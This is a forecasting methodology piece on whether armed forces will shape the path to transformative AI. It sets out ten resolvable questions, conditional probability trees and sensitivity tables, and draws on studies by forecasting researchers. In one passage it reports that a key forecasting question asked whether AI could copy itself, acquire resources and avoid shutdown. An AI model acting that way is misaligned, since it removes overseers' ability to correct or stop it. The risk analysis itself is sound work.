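In the questions below, "US developers" means Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and "Chinese developers" means Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Successor companies count. Before forecasting opens, the organisers name a council of five, which resolves questions by majority vote and publishes its reasons. Unless a question gives another rule, the council waits 90 days after the deadline for evidence to emerge, then resolves the question "no" if none has.

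Questions 1 to 3 are about acceleration, 4 to 6 about distortion, and 7 to 10 about state control.

1. **Will Congress provide at least $10 billion for military AI and autonomy for fiscal 2029? At least $57.8 billion?** The deadline is 31 December 2029.
   - *Source:* enacted spending laws and their explanatory statements. Add up the lines for DAWG, government-owned AI infrastructure, AI-enabled deterrence, AI pace-setting projects and their successors.
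   - *Edge cases:* requests and committee bills don't count. Multi-year money counts in full if it becomes law during fiscal 2029 or if the law assigns it to that year.
   - *Fallback:* the DoD's budget documents for the following year, then a council estimate.

2. **Will the US federal government provide at least 10% of annual revenue at Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI?** The question covers financial years that end by 31 December 2029, and closes on 30 June 2030.
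   - *Source:* annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.
   - *Edge cases:* revenue from rockets or satellites doesn't count if xAI reports jointly with another business. Sales through a reseller count only if the developer discloses them.
   - *Fallback:* audited accounts that two major news organisations have seen. The question is void for a company with neither.

3. **Will the US government block an agreed slowdown because of a rival's military?** At least three US developers must first sign a public agreement, by 31 December 2029, to stop or cap the training of new general models for at least 90 days. The government must then forbid the agreement, or refuse a written request to enforce it, by 31 December 2030.
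   - *Source:* the agreement and official statements.
   - *Edge cases:* the government must mention a foreign state's armed forces or weapons. A general remark about beating China isn't enough.
   - *Fallback:* the council judges the stated reason. The question is void if no such agreement exists.

4. **Will at least two US developers' public models refuse half as many military prompts, with little change on other sensitive subjects?** Compare the newest public models in January 2027 and December 2028. Refusals of other sensitive prompts must fall by less than 10%.
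   - *Source:* a test of 500 prompts of each kind, which an independent group runs and keeps private so that developers can't train on it.
   - *Edge cases:* models for government customers don't count. A developer that refused fewer than 25 military prompts at the start drops out, because small changes would look large.
   - *Fallback:* a second group reruns the test from saved prompts. The question is void if nobody ran the first test.

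5. **Will public evidence show that a DoD agreement requires a US developer to change its general model?** The deadline is 31 December 2027.
   - *Source:* signed contracts, court records or company filings.
   - *Edge cases:* a special version with fewer refusals doesn't count, and neither does a draft. If the two sides disagree about whether a document is final, as OpenAI and The Intercept did, someone must produce a signed copy.
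   - *Fallback:* the council may accept matching public statements from the developer and the DoD.

6. **Will China publish a binding rule that gives its armed forces a role in approving or adapting Chinese developers' general models?** The deadline is 31 December 2029.
   - *Source:* laws, regulations and notices on official Chinese websites.
   - *Edge cases:* civilian content reviews and voluntary military purchases don't count. A rule for models that only the military uses doesn't count either.
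   - *Fallback:* archived copies of the text, which two council members who read Chinese check independently.

7. **Will the US government control a US developer's general AI work?** The deadline is 31 December 2030. Control means more than half of the votes, or the legal power to start and stop training together with a right to the finished model.
   - *Source:* laws, signed orders and company filings.
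   - *Edge cases:* minority stakes, export restrictions, safety tests and priority orders don't count. A temporary takeover counts if it lasts 30 days.
   - *Fallback:* the council decides from published legal documents. If the answer is "yes", it separately judges whether the main stated reason was military.

8. **Will the US government issue a compulsory order for a US developer to train or supply a model for military use?** The deadline is 31 December 2028.
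   - *Source:* the order itself, court records or company filings.
   - *Edge cases:* threats don't count, and neither does a ban on doing business. An order that a court later suspends does count.
   - *Fallback:* confirmation from both the developer and a government official. A secret order counts only if it becomes public in time.

9. **Will Chinese state bodies control a Chinese developer's general AI work?** The deadline is 31 December 2030, and the definition of control is the same as in question 7.
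   - *Source:* China's public company register and stock-exchange filings.
   - *Edge cases:* add together the votes of all state bodies and state-owned companies. The small "golden shares" that state funds hold in some internet companies count only if they carry the powers over training and models in question 7.
   - *Fallback:* the council weighs reports from two news organisations with independent sources, and judges separately whether the motive was military.

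10. **Will public evidence show that the US armed forces directed a training run of more than 10^26 operations? That China's did?** The deadline for both is 31 December 2030, and each country gets its own answer.
    - *Source:* official documents or a published compute estimate from Epoch AI.
    - *Edge cases:* a contractor's run counts if the military decided when it started and stopped. Adapting a company's finished model doesn't count unless the adaptation alone passes the threshold.
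    - *Fallback:* the council estimates compute from chips, speed and time, and answers "yes" only if it puts the chance of a qualifying run at 90% or more.

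## Combining the forecasts into one estimate

State control would make distortion and a change in timing more likely, so a forecaster can't add up the chances of the three. A conditional tree accounts for this because the forecaster estimates each probability given the answers to the earlier questions.

With one set of illustrative inputs, a probability tree gives a 52% chance that armed forces shape the path to transformative AI. Stricter definitions of "shape" lower the figure to 27%, about as large a change as a strong piece of evidence would produce.

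### How experts built conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried the method on a different question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes one-hour interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with an excellent forecasting record). Each person first gave a probability of extinction, then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best one, said what their extinction forecast would be if it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070.

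A team of question writers turned these ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each question, which helped the team choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question.

To measure how informative a question is, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how far its answer would move a forecast on average. If the forecast moves from q to p, the size of the move is

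D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The question's value of information is the average of D for a "yes" and D for a "no", weighted by the chance of each answer. Dividing this by the value of learning the final outcome, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove.

Suppose a forecaster gives military influence a 50% chance. A dramatic event with a 1% chance of happening would raise the forecast to 90%, and a milder one with a 40% chance would raise it to 60%. Learning whether the dramatic event happens would remove about 0.5% of the uncertainty on average, compared with about 1.9% for the milder event, so the question about the milder event is nearly four times as informative.

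McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were 11 times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, which don't try to maximise this measure. It also rests on seven or eight people. The most informative 2030 question, on whether AI systems will stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, removed 3.55% of the uncertainty on average, but one superforecaster's answer removed 25%. Without that person, the average would be about 0.5%.

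Of the questions that the superforecasters rated in detail, the two closest to military AI didn't score highly. The superforecasters expected the answer to a question about an AI arms race to remove 0.26% of their uncertainty about extinction, and the answer to one about AI in nuclear weapons systems to remove 0.68%. But the same questions could be much more informative about whether armed forces influence AI companies.

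### How far near-term questions settle disagreements

Even a good near-term question can leave most of a long-term disagreement unresolved. FRI tested this in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a near-permanent collapse) by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the remaining gap, because both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

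The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. The best question was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A "yes" would widen that pair's gap to about 30 points, because the worried participant would become much more worried. The gap narrows on average only because both participants thought "no" was more likely.

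Some evidence mattered to only one group. After a declared war of at least a year between major powers, the worried participants' median forecast would have risen to 40%, while the sceptics' would have reached only 0.2%. So two people who disagree about military AI may need to watch different indicators.

Several surprising events together could settle more disagreement than the answer to any single question, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants what they would think in that case. Military influence may also be easier to agree on than extinction, since contracts and takeovers leave records. Even so, the ten questions for 2027–2030 probably won't settle most disagreements.

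### A small tree for military influence

The tree below assumes that transformative AI arrives at some point. The first branch is whether a government takes control of a leading project. If not, the second branch is whether military influence distorts development. If neither happens, the third is whether military influence makes transformative AI arrive materially earlier or later. All the inputs are illustrative.

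| Branch | Broad definition | Input | Strict definition | Input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State control | Most of the votes, or power over training plus the finished model | 15% | The same | 15% |
| Distortion, without state control | A lasting change at one leading developer or in federal safety rules | 30% | A lasting change in most leading developers' general models | 10% |
| Change in timing, without either | At least half a year | 20% | At least two years | 5% |

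The chance of at least one of these is 100% minus the chance of none:

- Broad: 1 − 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 52.4%
- Strict: 1 − 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 27.3%

| Where the path through the tree ends | Broad | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State control | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Distortion, without state control | 25.5% | 8.5% |
| Change in timing only | 11.9% | 3.8% |
| No military influence | 47.6% | 72.7% |

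If 70% of the timing changes are accelerations, the broad 11.9% splits into about 8.3% for acceleration and 3.6% for delay.

The 15% estimate for state control covers a US takeover for any reason, including an accident. Counting only takeovers with a military cause would reduce that estimate to about 10% and lower the totals to 50% and 23%.

The 52% estimate assumes that transformative AI arrives. If a forecaster gives that an 80% chance, the chance that it arrives and that armed forces shape the path is 0.8 × 52%, or about 42%. A tree with an early deadline would underestimate the chance of delay. For example, a tree that covers only arrivals by 2035 leaves out any case in which a war delays AI until 2037.

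### Definitions against evidence

Two forecasters could agree on every fact and still report 52% and 27% because they use different definitions. Agreeing on a definition would close that gap completely. For evidence to move a single forecaster from 52% to 27%, an observation would have to be about three times as likely in a world without military influence as in a world with it, and few of the available indicators are that strong. If one near-term question closed 5% of the gap, as in FRI's study, the two forecasts would move little more than one percentage point closer.

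Surveys about the arrival of AI have the same problem. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In answers from December 2024, the date was 2042, 19 years earlier. But when researchers were asked when all occupations could be automated, the date was 2098. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording probably explain part of it.

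### What goes wrong if the branches are treated as independent

The 30% for distortion applies only if there is no state takeover. The overall chance is higher because a government that ran a leading project would almost certainly make it more secretive. Suppose a takeover brings distortion 90% of the time and a change in timing 60% of the time, and distortion without a takeover comes with a change in timing 35% of the time. The overall chances are then 15% for a state takeover, 39% for distortion and about 30% for a change in timing.

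A forecaster who treated those three figures as independent would get 1 − 0.85 × 0.61 × 0.70, or about 64%, instead of 52%. They would also greatly underestimate the chance that all three happen, which is probably the most important outcome in the tree. Multiplying the overall chances gives 1.8%, but the linked figures give 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 8.1%.

One way to avoid the mistake is to ask about every combination of outcomes. McCaslin and colleagues did this with seven superforecasters and four questions, which made 16 scenarios. On average, the superforecasters would be 10.7 times as worried about extinction if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as worried if none did. The three yes-or-no claims here make only eight scenarios, so the exercise is manageable.

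Forecasters should also check that their answers are consistent with each other, because many of FRI's participants at first gave answers that weren't. For example, someone who gives war a 50% chance, and state control a 30% chance if there is a war, can't give state control only a 10% chance overall, because the chance of both war and state control is already 15%.

These links don't show what causes what. Most participants in the adversarial collaboration seem to have treated an event as a sign of what the world was like. New AI rules, for instance, might show that something had alarmed the government. Similarly, in the tree above, fear of a rival might cause both a takeover and the distortion.

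The estimates for the separate routes can go through the same tree:

- **State control:** about 10% with a military cause.
- **Distortion:** 15% through rivalry and 20% through military customers.
- **Acceleration:** 5% through money and 9% through rivalry.
- **Delay:** 2% to 3% through competition for chips, researchers and similar routes, 1% through rivalry and 1.5% through sabotage.

These outcomes overlap, since a White House that rejects safety rules because of China would probably reject a slowdown too. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 50%. Reasonable estimates that allow for the overlap are 10% for state control, 28% for distortion without state control, and 13% for a change in timing without either. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.72 × 0.87, or about 44%. This figure uses something close to the broad definitions, and its inputs are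 rough judgments.

### Which input matters most

The table shows what happens to the total when one input is half or twice its original value and the others stay the same.

| Input that changes | Broad total | Strict total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State control | 48% to 61% | 21% to 40% |
| Distortion, without state control | 42% to 73% | 23% to 35% |
| Change in timing, without either | 46% to 64% | 25% to 31% |

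Distortion affects the estimate most under the broad definitions, while state control does under the strict ones. Better evidence about contracts and model behaviour would therefore improve the broad estimate more than better evidence about takeovers.

Distortion stands out mainly because its probability is both large and uncertain. Doubling 30% adds more percentage points than doubling 15%. Raising any one broad input by ten points instead would raise the total by 5.6 to 6.8 points.

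The choice of source for state control noticeably changes the broad total. Replacing 15% with the 34% from the workshop on a government-led project would raise the total to 63%.

### How the arrival date changes the answer

Two current forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive are 15 years apart. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that their abilities soon far exceed people's. The later forecast, from AI Impacts, is 2042.

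Neither forecast is exactly about transformative AI. Machines that beat people at every task would more than qualify, so researchers who expect them in 2042 might expect transformative AI sooner.

Both forecasts also have weaknesses. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the most influential new evidence for short timelines is a METR report on Anthropic. The report concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic redacted the most important data. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the fast forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

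The AI Impacts answers were already more than 18 months old when the survey was published. The response rate was 10%, and people who work at frontier developers were probably underrepresented. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that even AI experts had underestimated it. That is a reason to expect transformative AI before 2042, but not necessarily in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi also expects fast progress, but puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

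If transformative AI arrives early, ordinary military influence will have had little time to affect it. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command isn't due to start work until October 2027, and the data centre at Dugway is due to open in 2029. It would also be harder for military influence to bring the arrival forward by half a year. For an arrival at the end of 2027, 30 months of progress would have to fit into the 24 months from January 2026, a speed-up of 25%. For an arrival at the end of 2042, a speed-up of about 3% would be enough.

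Emergency control works differently because a government can issue an order in days. In February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the DoD's terms. If officials believed that an intelligence explosion had begun, they might take over a project they would otherwise have left alone. But a takeover or an enforced pause could delay transformative AI, so a forecaster who assumes it arrives in 2027 is partly assuming that neither held it up.

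The inputs below are again illustrative and use the broad definitions.

| Branch | Arrival by 2028, no emergency response | Arrival by 2028, emergency response likely | Arrival around 2042 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State control | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Distortion, without state control | 20% | 20% | 45% |
| Change in timing, without either | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| At least one | 35% | 50% | 69% |

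Someone who thinks the early and late dates are equally likely, and expects no emergency response from governments, gets an average 52% chance of military influence. If they give the early date an 80% chance instead, the estimate falls to 42%, or 54% if an emergency response is likely. With these inputs, shorter timelines reduce the chance of military influence whether or not an emergency response is likely, but by less if it is.

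### Updating the estimate

The forecaster should use each observation to update the branch it is about, then recalculate the total. Suppose the US government orders a company to train a model and hand it over, and such an order is ten times as likely in a world heading for state control as in one that is not. The probability of state control then rises from 15% to 64%, and the broad total from 52% to 80%. Applying the same factor directly to the total would give 92%, which is too high because the order is weak evidence about distortion or timing in worlds where no takeover follows.

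Forecasters should also record why they changed their minds. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) is a good example. In it, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His reasons included results from new models and a faster estimated trend. He also now thought that AI would need to handle tasks that take people one year, rather than three. Because these reasons are listed separately, a reader who rejects the one-year requirement can still use the new data.

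The AI Futures Project has also published changes to its timelines several times a year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and reported only slightly shorter timelines. Regular updates make it harder to react only to alarming news. For military influence, a quarterly review would be enough, with an extra one after a war, a takeover or a major court ruling. The DoD steering committee's public report, due on 31 January 2027, is a good occasion for the first review.

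If a definition changes, the forecaster should recalculate the old estimate under the new definition before comparing the two. Otherwise a fall from 52% to 27% could look like good news when only the definition has changed.

AI systems could make frequent updates cheaper, but their forecasts need checking. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, however, FRI found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind a tree requires.

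### Reporting a range

A report of the estimate should separate disagreement about definitions from uncertainty about the inputs. The table does this by halving and doubling all three inputs at once.

| Definition | Estimate | All inputs halved | All inputs doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 52% | 29% | 83% |
| Strict | 27% | 14% | 50% |

These ranges are wide because they assume that every input is wrong in the same direction. They aren't confidence intervals, and nobody has the data to calculate any.

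A short version could read, "If transformative AI arrives, there is about a 52% chance (range 29% to 83%) that military influence brings state control, a lasting change at a leading developer or in federal safety rules, or a shift of at least half a year in its arrival date." It should also give the strict figure, the date of the forecast, the assumed arrival date and the probability of each branch. A reader who cares only about who controls the technology needs the 15% for that branch rather than the combined 52%.
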